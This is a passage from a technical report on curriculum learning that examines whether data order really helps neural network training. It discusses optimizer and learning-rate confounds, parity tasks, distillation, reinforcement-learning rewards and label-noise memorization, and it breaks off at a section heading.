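Weber and colleagues noticed the problem while studying commentaries, an earlier method in which a second network, the teacher, learns a curriculum. The teacher multiplies each example's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. The teachers learned sensible-looking policies. They gave low, very uneven weights at first, somewhat favoring low-loss examples, and higher, more uniform weights later. Networks trained this way learned faster than networks without a teacher.

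Weber and colleagues replaced each example's weight with the average weight of its batch. This removed all information about which examples were easy, yet the curriculum worked just as well. Some simple schedules that raised every weight over time had a similar benefit, while lowering the weights did harm and a constant weight of 0.5 made no difference. Adam's updates were larger than normal while the weights were rising. When the researchers set the decay rates of both of Adam's moving averages to 0.99, the updates returned to normal size and the gain in accuracy disappeared.

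They also tried two ordinary curricula, based on sentence length and on loss, when fine-tuning a language model to recognise paraphrases. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. The tuned learning rate was five times the low one.

| Learning rate | Curriculum | Step 750 | Converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 77.8 | 88.2 |
| Low | Sentence length | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Low | Loss | 84.2 | 88.4 |
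| Tuned | None | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| Tuned | Sentence length | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| Tuned | Loss | 79.5 | 90.0 |

At the low learning rate, the curricula were 5 to 6 points ahead at step 750 but roughly level at the end, which looks like a speed effect. Raising the learning rate gave the run without a curriculum a larger early gain of almost 10 points, and the curricula then fell behind. Well-tuned Adam without a curriculum matched or beat every curriculum that Weber and colleagues tried.

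These experiments used fairly small image classifiers and short fine-tuning runs, so they don't rule out effects of order in long pretraining runs. But when the runs use Adam, a curriculum's advantage at a single learning rate is weak evidence for an effect of order. A more convincing experiment would tune the learning rate separately for each arm and record the size of the updates.

### Learning-rate decay and late data

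Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which works well for shuffled data. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of schedules for language models, found that lowering the rate in a straight line to zero consistently beat the common practice of stopping at a tenth of the peak rate. A model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss with 80 tokens per weight when the rate fell to zero than with 200 when it stopped at a tenth of the peak.

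A decaying learning rate schedule chosen for shuffled data can put a curriculum at a disadvantage, because the model takes its smallest steps on whatever text the curriculum places last. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first tenth of the data receives 19% of the total learning rate and the last tenth receives 1%. In a shuffled run, the text at the end is much like the text at the beginning, so the small final steps don't affect one kind of text more than another.

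Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text by quality instead of difficulty, using a classifier that scored how closely each document resembled sources such as instruction data and popular explanatory posts. When the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, training from low to high quality gave a clearly lower validation loss than shuffled training. With two standard decay schedules, most of this advantage disappeared. It shrank further when the decay started earlier or ended at a lower rate.

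They explain this by splitting each gradient into a signal, which is the average over many batches, and noise specific to the batch. A small learning rate reduces the noise, but it also reduces what the network learns from the text. They suggest either ending at about a third of the peak rate or keeping the rate constant and averaging the weights of the last few checkpoints, which cancels some of the noise without making the updates smaller.

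A curriculum with moderate decay and weight averaging scored 1.64% higher on standard benchmarks than shuffled text with ordinary decay. Comparing runs with different schedules seems fair if each schedule suits its data order, and *Straight to Zero* suggests that strong decay suits shuffled text. Every run also used the same text. Recency is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the researchers measured validation loss on high-quality text, which the sorted run had just been training on.

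Luo and colleagues also tested an interleaved order, dividing the text into three stages and sorting within each. This order did better than sorting the whole set but worse than shuffling under cosine decay, and it lost its advantage over full sorting under a constant learning rate. Some earlier teams had turned to interleaving because simple sorting seemed to fail, and the learning rate may have contributed to that apparent failure. Conversely, most runs in *Beyond Random Sampling* used a constant rate, which may have helped its curricula do well.

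### A ranking that reverses with the schedule

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which a language model first trains on web text and then also on a limited supply of mathematics. Each comparison kept the total number of tokens and the number of mathematics tokens fixed. The options included saving all the mathematics for a final mathematics-only stage and starting it earlier, mixed with web text. The main model had 630 million weights. It trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematics.

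The mixed stage gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this second period, but the pure final stage did when the rate stayed constant. The reversal occurred with all three amounts of mathematics and again in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 3 billion weights for each token. A team that tested only one of these schedules could have drawn a general conclusion about data order that was false under the other.

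Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The table shows the share of the total learning rate that the mathematics receives.

| Placement of the mathematics | Decay to zero | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last tenth of training, unmixed | 1% | 10% |
| Last fifth, half of each batch | 2% | 10% |
| Last half, a fifth of each batch | 5% | 10% |
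| Throughout, a tenth of each batch | 10% | 10% |

The paper works out the argument exactly for a simplified model with a quadratic loss. Let R(s) be the total learning rate applied to mathematics data after time s. For a feature that only the mathematics teaches, the initial error is multiplied by e^(−2λR(0)) by the end of training, where λ measures how strongly the mathematics data drives that feature. Noise that enters at time s is multiplied by e^(−2λR(s)). Under a constant rate, R(0) is the same for every placement, so placement affects only the noise. Putting the mathematics last is then best, because nearly all of the mathematics comes after the noise and can reduce it. Under strong decay, moving some mathematics earlier raises R(0), and the resulting reduction in the initial error can outweigh the extra noise left at the end.

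The study also varied when the learning rate decay began. In all 19 sweeps, the best schedule kept the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40% of the mathematics period. These results compare the loss on mathematics after a fixed number of steps, so they can't establish a mechanism effect.

The learning-rate schedule can matter much more than the data order. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) used 4 billion training tokens, of which 4 million came from a target subject. For mathematics, mixing web text into the final stage helped as much as having 1.85 times as much target data. Decaying the learning rate over only the last 10% of training, instead of throughout, helped as much as having about 28 times as much.

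### A two-by-two example

Li and colleagues crossed two learning-rate schedules with two data mixtures. The cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout the run, while the other holds it constant until the last 10%, then lowers it. In two of the four runs, they also raised the share of curated text, such as books and academic papers, over that same 10%.

| Schedule | Ordinary mixture at the end | More curated text at the end |
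|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Baseline | Slightly worse than the baseline |
| Constant, then decay | Below 38.10 | 38.10, the best of the four |

Late curated text helped under the late-decay schedule and did slight harm under the cosine schedule, so neither row alone shows its general effect. Li and colleagues suspect that a network needs time to adjust to the new mixture and that the learning rate late in the cosine schedule is too low for this. If the late decay is linear and both schedules end at a tenth of the peak rate, the rate over the last 10% of training averages 55% of the peak with late decay and 11% with cosine.

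The small loss under cosine is the less certain result, since the report includes no repeats with other seeds. The curated runs also trained on more curated text in total, so the experiment changed the data mixture as well as the timing. To isolate the effect of order, the other runs would have needed the same extra text, spread throughout training.

### Where in training good data counts most

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer a way to find the best place for a limited supply of good text. They take a fully trained model, run it again on its own training batches in their original order, and plot the loss against the step at which each batch appeared:

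re-evaluation loss at step t = loss of the final network on batch t

The batches all come from the same shuffled mixture, so a low point on the curve marks a part of training that the final network has retained well, rather than a stretch of easier text. The researchers predicted that good data would help the network most if placed at the lowest point.

To test this, they trained ten models with 610 million weights on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich blend. Each model received the code-rich text in a different tenth of training. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The re-evaluation curve was lowest before the drop, and the model that received the code-rich text there had the lowest loss on held-out code-rich text. The ordinary training loss fell quickly after the drop, which might have suggested saving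 the code-rich text for that stage. Under two other schedules, the best place for the code-rich text was again the tenth of training where the re-evaluation curve was lowest.

The curve also depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step. In AdamW, the version of Adam that includes it, a past update shrinks by a fraction ελ per step, where λ is now the strength of the weight decay, so the weights retain updates for roughly 1/(ελ) steps. With ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, or the last fifth of a 50,000-step run. With weaker decay, the weights retain updates for longer and the low point comes earlier. Two teams could therefore compare the same data orders with different weight decay and disagree about which was better. Large changes to β₁ and β₂ hardly affected the curve, so this is a separate problem from the one Weber and colleagues found.

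Batch size can matter in the same way, because larger batches average out more noise. In a simplified linear model, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, prove that clean data belongs where

K(T − t) / b(t)²

is largest. Here b(t) is the batch size at time t, T is the end of training, and K measures how much of the noise from time t survives to the end. K is largest for recent noise. If the batch size is constant, clean data should therefore come last. If the batch size follows √K, growing towards the end, the expression has the same value throughout and every placement is equally good. The same reordering of the data would then be an improvement in one set-up and make no difference in the other.

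### Size, mixture, exposure and recency

Even when the arms share an optimizer and all its settings, a curriculum can change four properties of the data along with the order.

| Property | How a curriculum changes it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the available set | Early stages repeat a few examples | Random curriculum |
| Mixture of sources | Early stages may hold mostly one source, such as code | Sort within each source and keep the shares of the sources constant |
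| Total exposure | The network trains on some examples more often than others | Constant mixture with the same total exposure |
| Recency | The last stage favours one kind of example | The same long shuffled stage at the end of every arm |

The third control is simple to build. In the example at the start of the report, a curriculum of 10,000 draws used the easiest 250 examples 22 times each, the next 250 examples 10 times each, and the hardest 500 examples 4 times each. The matched arm would take 55% of every batch from the first group, 25% from the second and 20% from the third.

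No single control accounts for every effect on the list. The constant mixture, for example, matches the curriculum's total exposure to each group but not its final mixture.

*Curriculum Learning as Transport* compares an easy-to-hard curriculum with the same path in reverse and with a constant mixture, giving all three the same total exposure to each difficulty level. The curriculum moves gradually through neighbouring levels, following a path from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. The comparison covers 99 conditions (33 combinations of task and difficulty measure at three training budgets), with ten seeds for each. The constant mixture did worse than the curriculum on hard examples but better on easy ones. On the hardest level, the curriculum beat its reverse in 92 of the 99 conditions. Since total exposure to each level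 was the same, the timing of the examples must have mattered.

The study's ordinary baseline drew equally from all levels throughout. The table compares it with the easy-to-hard curriculum, in per cent.

| Budget | All levels, baseline | All levels, curriculum | Hardest level, baseline | Hardest level, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.6 | 56.6 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 79.7 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
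| Large | 92.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 89.7 |

The curriculum mostly traded accuracy on easier levels for accuracy on the hardest one. Its lead on the hardest level fell from 6.4 points at the small budget to 3.7 at the large one, which is consistent with a speed effect, although there was also less room for improvement at the large budget. Recency could still explain part of the lead at every budget. Exposure matching also doesn't control for Adam's step sizes. If hard levels have larger gradients, a run that moves from easy to hard takes larger steps than one that moves from hard to easy.

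The curriculum's effect also depended on how fast it moved through the levels. When the first and last stages each concentrated on very few levels, moving too fast or too slowly caused training to collapse. The effects were much weaker in fine-tuning experiments on real data, where the difficulty labels were less reliable.

### Why example weights can fade

Drawing an example twice as often has the same average effect on the gradient as doubling its loss. Research on weighted losses can therefore help predict whether the effect of a difference in exposure will last.

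Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

The reason is that these networks can classify every training image correctly. Consider one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1, and a classifier with the output s(x − b), where b is the boundary between the classes and s the steepness. The loss of a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−margin), where the margin is s(1 − b) for the positive example and s(1 + b) for the negative one. If the positive example has 256 times the weight, the pulls on the boundary balance when

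256 × e^(−s(1 − b)) = e^(−s(1 + b)),

which gives b = −2.8/s. At s = 5, the boundary lies at −0.55, well towards the negative example. At s = 50, it lies at −0.055, almost in the middle. Since a steeper output keeps reducing the loss, training keeps raising s, and the weights matter less and less.

The effect of data weighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases with heavily weighted data, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, after which the weights would still have a visible effect.

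The effect also lasted with L2 regularization, which penalises large network weights and so keeps s from growing. In residual networks, it lasted with batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network, but disappeared without it. The ResNets in the comparison by Wu and colleagues would normally include batch normalization, so differences in exposure may not fade there. Removing examples also had a lasting effect, unlike reducing their weight. A pacing function that never reaches the hard examples can therefore change the final solution even where the effect of weighting would fade.

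Byrd and Lipton report that 82% of their differently weighted models agreed on the label of a typical test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in seed. However, each differently weighted model was a majority vote of nine runs, which removes much of the variation between seeds, while the 78% comes from single runs. The differently weighted models could therefore agree more often even if the weights had some influence.

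Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the weights' effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises their result for training that stops after a finite number of steps. In that case, the weights can still affect how well a network generalizes, through the margins and by making the training data more like the data the network will be used on.

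Language models that make a single pass through their text are a different case, because they can't predict every word correctly. Suppose the next word after a certain phrase is "is" 60% of the time and "are" 40% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. The best probability to assign to "are" is 40%. If the loss on examples with "are" counts double, the best probability becomes 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 57%, and further training brings the network closer to 57%.

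### When the confound changes the solution

A difference in step size produces a pure speed effect if the steps are small and the noise from random batches is negligible. Two runs from the same weights then pass through the same states, and they reach each state at the same cumulative learning rate. In the notation C(t) = S(f(t)), f(t) is the step at which the shuffled run's cumulative learning rate equals the curriculum run's at step t. An optimizer that makes all of a curriculum's early steps 1.5 times as large would therefore make the curriculum appear to have a speed effect.

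Doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps covers the same distance, but it isn't equivalent because of noise. Each step adds four times as much noise variance, so the total doubles, and training can reach a different solution. *How Learning Rates Shape Neural Network Focus* (Lobacheva, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained with different learning rates concentrate on different parts of the data and generalize differently. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano and colleagues (2026) found that learning rate decay led to sharper minima in language models with 1 and 8 billion weights, meaning that the loss rises more steeply around the final weights. The models trained without decay did better after fine-tuning.

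When the effect of a difference in exposure fades, as it did in the cat and dog classifiers, it looks like a speed or route effect. A difference in exposure can also change the final solution if the network has to compromise between examples or never trains on some of them. Training both arms for longer would not remove that change, so only an arm with the same total exposure, and not a test for convergence, could distinguish it from a mechanism effect of order.

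## When faster learning means learning at all

The gains that Wu and colleagues found on short image-training budgets faded with longer training. On some tasks, though, the shuffled run is still at chance accuracy when the budget ends, while the curriculum run has solved the task. Even a gap this large could be a speed effect.

### Slow, impractically slow or trapped

The shuffled run may need more steps, perhaps 300,000 when the budget allowed only 100,000. It may need a training time that grows impractically fast with the size of the task. Or it may be stuck in a poor solution that more training would not change.

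A flat accuracy curve is consistent with all three. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a large network on a task that it eventually solved. Its accuracy stayed flat for about 9.7 million steps and then rose to its final level over roughly the next million, so anyone who had stopped at 9 million steps would have recorded a failure.

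Smaller versions of a task can help separate the last two possibilities. Suppose shuffled runs take 2,000 steps at size 3, 20,000 at size 4 and 200,000 at size 5. If the trend continues, size 10 would take 20 billion steps, so a failure after a million steps does not suggest a trap. If some runs at size 3 succeed within 2,000 steps and others are still failing after 10 million, a trap is more likely.

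### Learning times when some runs never finish

A run that is still unsolved at step 100,000 gives only a lower bound on its learning time. Leaving such runs out makes learning look faster than it is, and so does counting them as solved at their last step. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles these runs correctly. The share of runs still unsolved at step t is estimated by

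U(t) = product of (1 − sᵢ/nᵢ) over all solving times up to t,

where nᵢ is the number of unsolved runs still training just before solving time i, and sᵢ is the number that solve the task then. The table follows eight made-up runs, one of which a hardware fault stopped early.

| Step | Runs still training | Event | U(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | One run succeeds | 0.875 |
| 35,000 | 7 | One run succeeds | 0.75 |
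| 40,000 | 6 | One run crashes | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 5 | One run succeeds | 0.60 |
| 80,000 | 4 | One run succeeds | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 3 | Budget ends | 0.45 |

The median learning time is 80,000 steps, whereas the mean of the four successful runs is 46,250. The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to their progress, so cancelling runs that look hopeless will bias the curve.

A pure speed effect only stretches or compresses the shuffled curve U(t) in time, so the curriculum's curve is U(f(t)) for some increasing f. If the shuffled curve levels off permanently at 0.45 and the curriculum curve falls to 0.1, no f can match them, and some shuffled runs never learn. But a curve that is flat at the end of the budget may still fall later. If ten runs all fail for 100,000 steps each, the average learning time is above 330,000 steps at 95% confidence, provided success is equally likely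 at every step. That assumption fails if the network makes hidden progress, in which case every run might succeed at step 120,000.

Many studies report the success rate at only one length of training. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), for example, measures the share of random starting weights that lead to a perfect solution within a million training examples.

### Parity and the help of biased inputs

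In the parity task, each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. With k = 2 this is the exclusive-or function. The network has to discover which k inputs are relevant. For 6 relevant inputs out of 100, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets.

If every input is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and k is at least 2, no single input is correlated with the label, because the product of the other relevant inputs is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The product of any set of inputs except the right one is also uncorrelated with the label. A guess with five of the six inputs right therefore predicts the label no better than a guess with none right, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow.

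This changes if the inputs are independent and each has mean m. The covariance of input xᵢ with the label y is E[xᵢy] − E[xᵢ]E[y], where E is the average. For a relevant input, xᵢ² is always 1, so xᵢy is the product of the other k − 1 relevant inputs and

covariance = m^(k−1) − m × m^k = m^(k−1)(1 − m²).

For an irrelevant input, both terms are m^(k+1) and the covariance is zero. Simple correlations can now identify the relevant inputs.

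| Mean m | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance, k = 6 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Covariance, k = 20 | 0 | 0.0000014 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0 |

Training on biased inputs alone is not enough. With m = 0.8, an example with 100 inputs has about ten values of −1. Examples with fifty values of −1 almost never occur, so the network may get them wrong. A curriculum can use biased inputs first and unbiased ones second.

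Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, prove that a two-layer network can learn parities this way, for any even k, with computation that grows only polynomially with d. Their tighter bound is roughly d³k⁸. Earlier work had shown that gradient methods of limited precision, trained on unbiased inputs alone, need computation that grows as d to a power proportional to k. This is the second possibility, in which learning time becomes impractical as the task grows.

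The proof uses convenient starting weights and learning rates, and it trains the first layer on one large biased batch before training the second on unbiased inputs. The tighter bound also requires an unusual loss function. For questions about order, a more important limitation is that the run without a curriculum never receives biased inputs, so the two arms differ in the data used as well as its order.

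In one experiment, a small network learned the product of 20 inputs out of 100 in 16,000 epochs, with a first stage on biased inputs (m = 0.95). Its error on unbiased inputs stayed at 50% throughout that stage, then fell quickly in the second. Without a curriculum, the error was still 50% after 25,000 epochs. That is only about 1.6 times as long, so the experiment alone can't rule out that training without a curriculum is merely twice as slow. The theory makes a far longer delay likely.

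Cornacchia and Mossel also plotted learning time against the initial bias for a product of 10 inputs, but they left out every setting that took more than 100,000 steps. These settings had m near 0 or almost ±1, where the covariance is smallest. Marking them as lower bounds would have shown how sharply the benefit depends on the bias.

This kind of curriculum fails on some tasks. Suppose the label is the product of one set of inputs when few inputs are +1, and of a different set otherwise. A first stage with mostly −1 inputs teaches the network the first set, which doesn't help on unbiased inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a task of this kind that it can't teach efficiently. They conjecture that changing the bias gradually would work.

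### Parity with the same data set in both arms

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, remove the difference in available data by using the same data set for both arms. A fraction ρ of the examples are sparse, meaning they have few values of −1, and the rest are unbiased. The curriculum run trains on the sparse examples first and then on the full data set.

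In shuffled batches, the unbiased examples shrink the gap in covariance between relevant and irrelevant inputs to ρ times its value in the sparse examples. At ρ = 0.01, the gap is 100 times smaller and takes about 10,000 times as many examples to detect, so the shuffled run needs far more steps to find the relevant inputs.

Let d be the number of inputs and ρ the fraction of examples that are sparse. Abbe and colleagues prove that when ρ is below d⁻⁴, a curriculum run can learn in about d steps, while shuffled training of a network of similar size needs at least about d². The lower bound covers parities of large enough degree and gradient descent with added noise, and no comparable bound is known for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The curriculum result relies on training one layer at a time. With 100 inputs, fewer than one example in 100 million can be sparse, so collecting even 100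 sparse examples would mean searching through 10 billion, and the theorem's step counts don't include that search.

The experiments used less extreme data and trained all layers together. For a product of 5 inputs out of 100, curriculum training took the same time at every ρ, while shuffled training took longer as ρ fell. With a million examples, shuffled training could learn the task even without any sparse ones, so at this size it was slower but still able to succeed.

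At ρ = 0.5, the curriculum took longer than shuffled training. This suggests that its advantage at low ρ comes more from how often the network trains on sparse examples in a limited number of steps than from when it trains on them. Training on a constant mixture with the same total exposure to sparse examples as the curriculum would test this. The benefit also depended on the target function. When the label combined a product of five inputs with a product of six others, the curriculum helped the network learn the first product but not the second.

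### Learning from a half-trained teacher

Panigrahi and colleagues obtained a similar signal without biasing the inputs, by using progressive distillation. In ordinary distillation, a small student network learns to copy the outputs of a larger teacher network. In progressive distillation, the student learns from a series of the teacher's checkpoints instead of only the final one.

The task was to compute the product of 6 inputs out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. The student copied one intermediate checkpoint of the teacher for a million steps and then copied the finished teacher. The researchers compared checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the teacher's sudden improvement, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Only the student that first copied the middle one reached 100% accuracy. The teacher's errors at that point revealed which inputs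 mattered, because its outputs were correlated with each of the six relevant inputs separately. This correlation faded as the teacher improved further.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed k and target accuracy, a student can learn from two well-chosen checkpoints with a number of examples that grows roughly as d². Learning from the correct labels alone takes at least about d^(k−1) examples, or d⁵ when k = 6. The proof assumes large batches with little noise, but the experiments used one example per step.

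A weaker version of the pattern appears in language models. On text from an artificial grammar, the most useful checkpoint came midway through the teacher's rapid improvement, when the teacher relied most on neighbouring words. Students trained on that checkpoint did better than students of the finished teacher, but the ordinary students still did better than chance. In all these experiments, the curriculum changes the answers the student learns from but not the inputs, so it isn't a reordering of fixed examples.

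### The Pentomino puzzle

An older result shows how a task that seems impossible to learn can turn out to be only slow to learn. Gülçehre and Bengio (2013), in *Knowledge Matters*, trained networks to judge whether three shapes in an image were all the same, despite rotation and changes of size. They reported that every method they tried without hints did no better than chance. The hints were labels for the shape in each part of the image. Part of the network first learned to predict these labels, and the rest then learned to compare the shapes.

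The journal version, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), is less absolute. With 80,000 training images, the same design had a test error of 0.01% with hints and 12.4% without them. A larger version without hints reached 6.7%, while an ordinary network remained at 50%. Gülçehre and Bengio called the places where training stalls "effective local minima". The term covers both true traps and places that the optimizer can't leave in a reasonable time, so it doesn't distinguish a slow run from a trapped one.

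Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, later solved the task without hints, using a much smaller network and newer training methods. They also rebuilt the original network and found that it began to improve after more than 1,000 epochs. The original failure was therefore at least partly due to training length and settings. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) tested a version with two shapes, and its networks learned to compare shapes they had never trained on. Networks whose internal features changed more during training needed fewer training shapes.

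The hints also added information, because the guided network received a label for each of 64 image patches, while the unguided network received one label per image. We therefore can't attribute the hints' benefit to order.

### Small networks that stay trapped

Some runs do seem to be trapped. *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (2018) trained networks to judge whether a maze could be solved, and 3 of 7 sets of positive starting weights led to a good solution. When the starting weights could also be negative, none of 14 attempts brought the error below 44% in 500 epochs. This doesn't prove that those runs were trapped, since longer training might have lowered the error.

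In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) studied a task where it is possible to work out theoretically how a network gets stuck. The data form four clusters, two for each class, arranged like the four input patterns of exclusive-or. A network needs at least one hidden unit for each cluster. If two units start out drawn to the same cluster, another cluster may be left without one, and in the noise-free case the network never recovers.

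One study compared an easy-first curriculum with the same examples shuffled, using equations that describe training when the number of inputs is very large. The easy examples had more clearly separated clusters. At moderate noise, more of the four-unit networks covered all four clusters with the curriculum than with shuffled examples. Longer training made the difference in speed negligible, but this advantage remained, even when the 1,000 easy examples were only 0.1% of the total.

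Both arms had the same exposure, and extra training didn't close the gap, so the result is strong evidence for a mechanism effect, in which order changes how often training finds the good solution. At very low noise, however, the curriculum sometimes did harm by committing the network to a poor solution that random fluctuations would otherwise have helped it escape.

Larger networks depend less on the curriculum. If each hidden unit settles on one of the four clusters at random, 4 units cover all the clusters 9% of the time, 10 units 78% and 20 units 99%. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that the curriculum's advantage shrank as they added units, and they suggest this is one reason curricula do so little for large image classifiers.

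### Rewards that an agent never reaches

The problem is more extreme in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, than in parity, where every example comes with a label. A common method makes the actions in a successful attempt more probable, in proportion to the reward. If the only reward is 1 for complete success, an agent that always fails gets an update of zero.

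Suppose the agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. Choosing at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. A curriculum can start the agent one choice from the goal, where half of its random attempts succeed, and move the start back one choice each time the agent masters a stage. If each stage takes 100 attempts, the whole task takes 2,000.

Most of that saving comes from having easy starting points, whatever their order. If the agent started each attempt at a random one of the 20 positions, about a twentieth of its attempts would start at the stage it was ready to learn. It would need at most about 40,000 attempts, which is 20 times as many as with the curriculum but far fewer than a million. If an experiment compares the curriculum only with an agent that always starts at the beginning, the whole difference will look like an effect of order.

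The same difficulty arises when training rewards a language model for correct answers to hard problems. Some methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from that problem if every attempt fails. With a success rate of 1% and eight attempts, this happens on 92% of problems. Training on easier problems first can raise the success rate on harder ones enough for them to provide a signal. An agent can also be truly trapped, for example if it learns to collect a small reward nearby and stops trying anything else.

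### Speed effect or mechanism effect?

There is a good case for calling the parity gains speed or route effects. Two networks that have learned the right product give the same answers on every input, and these experiments give no evidence that their internal computations differ. Calling the gains mechanism effects would also make the category depend on the training budget. Shuffled training solved the product of five inputs, so the same curriculum would have a speed effect on that task and a mechanism effect on a larger one, or on the same task with a slower computer.

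The argument for a mechanism effect is that the shuffled run can't really reach a solution that takes more steps than anyone could ever run. If it needs 10²⁰ steps, every shuffled network that anyone can build, test or use will still be guessing, while the curriculum network will have learned the rule. The line between learning slowly and never learning is also blurred in theory, because noise in gradient descent may eventually free a trapped network, so a run that seems permanently stuck may just need a very long time.

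The first view fits the parity results better. A mechanism effect changes which solution training settles on, and a shuffled run that is still performing at chance has not settled on one. In the four-cluster task, by contrast, the trapped networks had settled on a different solution, which left out at least one cluster. If it isn't known whether the shuffled run has settled, as with the original Pentomino network, it is best to leave the result unclassified and report it as a lower bound, with the number and length of the runs.

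## Clean-first training with noisy labels

Shuffled training on parity failed because it stopped too soon. But when some labels are wrong, training longer can do harm because the network eventually learns the wrong labels too. Easy-first curricula clearly beat shuffled training with noisy labels, even in full-length runs, but the gain may come from keeping wrong labels out of training rather than from the order of the examples.

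### Measuring memorization

Label noise means that some training examples have the wrong label, such as a photograph of a deer labelled "cat". Researchers often add it deliberately by changing a known share of the labels at random. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measure two fractions of the mislabelled training examples:

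M = share for which the network outputs the wrong label it was given

R = share for which the network outputs the true label

Suppose a ten-class training set has 1,000 mislabelled images. Early in training, the network might output the true label for 700 of them, the given wrong label for 40 and some other label for 260. R is then 0.70 and M is 0.04.

Most of that 4% is due to chance. The network gets 30% of these images wrong, and if it spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3.3% of its answers will match the given label by chance. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this as Cohen's kappa does, which leaves an agreement score of less than 0.01 here.

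Other definitions of memorization also cover correct labels. *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes one by Feldman: the probability that a network outputs an example's label after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. An unusual but correctly labelled photograph might score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. M requires no retraining, but researchers have to know which labels are wrong.

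### Why correct labels usually come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network 100 times from different starting points, for one epoch each time. With real data, it classified many images correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time. With random inputs or labels, the images differed much less in difficulty. For networks trained on noise, a small change to the pixels also changed the answer on many more images. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones.

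Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain this through the gradient. For the usual classification loss, it is the average over all examples of

J × (p − y).

Here p is the network's predicted probability for each class, y is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others, and J describes how the weights affect the network's outputs. A wrong label changes p − y but not J.

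Suppose a two-class training set has 100 examples of one class, 80 labelled correctly and 20 incorrectly. At the start, the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so the difference between the predicted probability and the label, p − y, has size 0.5 for every example. On the features that all 100 examples share, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30. The network's predictions therefore move towards the true class on all 100 examples, including the mislabelled ones.

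As the probability of the true class rises, each correct label contributes less and each wrong label more. At 0.8, the two groups' totals are equal (80 × 0.2 = 16 and 20 × 0.8 = 16), so the shared features stop changing. But each wrong label now contributes four times as much as each correct one. Every example also has features of its own, such as background details, and the network can use these to fit a wrong label without changing its answers on other examples much.

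Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier goes through both phases when the data form two clusters and have almost as many dimensions as examples. They also observe both phases in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) similarly finds that correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training and lose that dominance later.

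### Exceptions to the pattern

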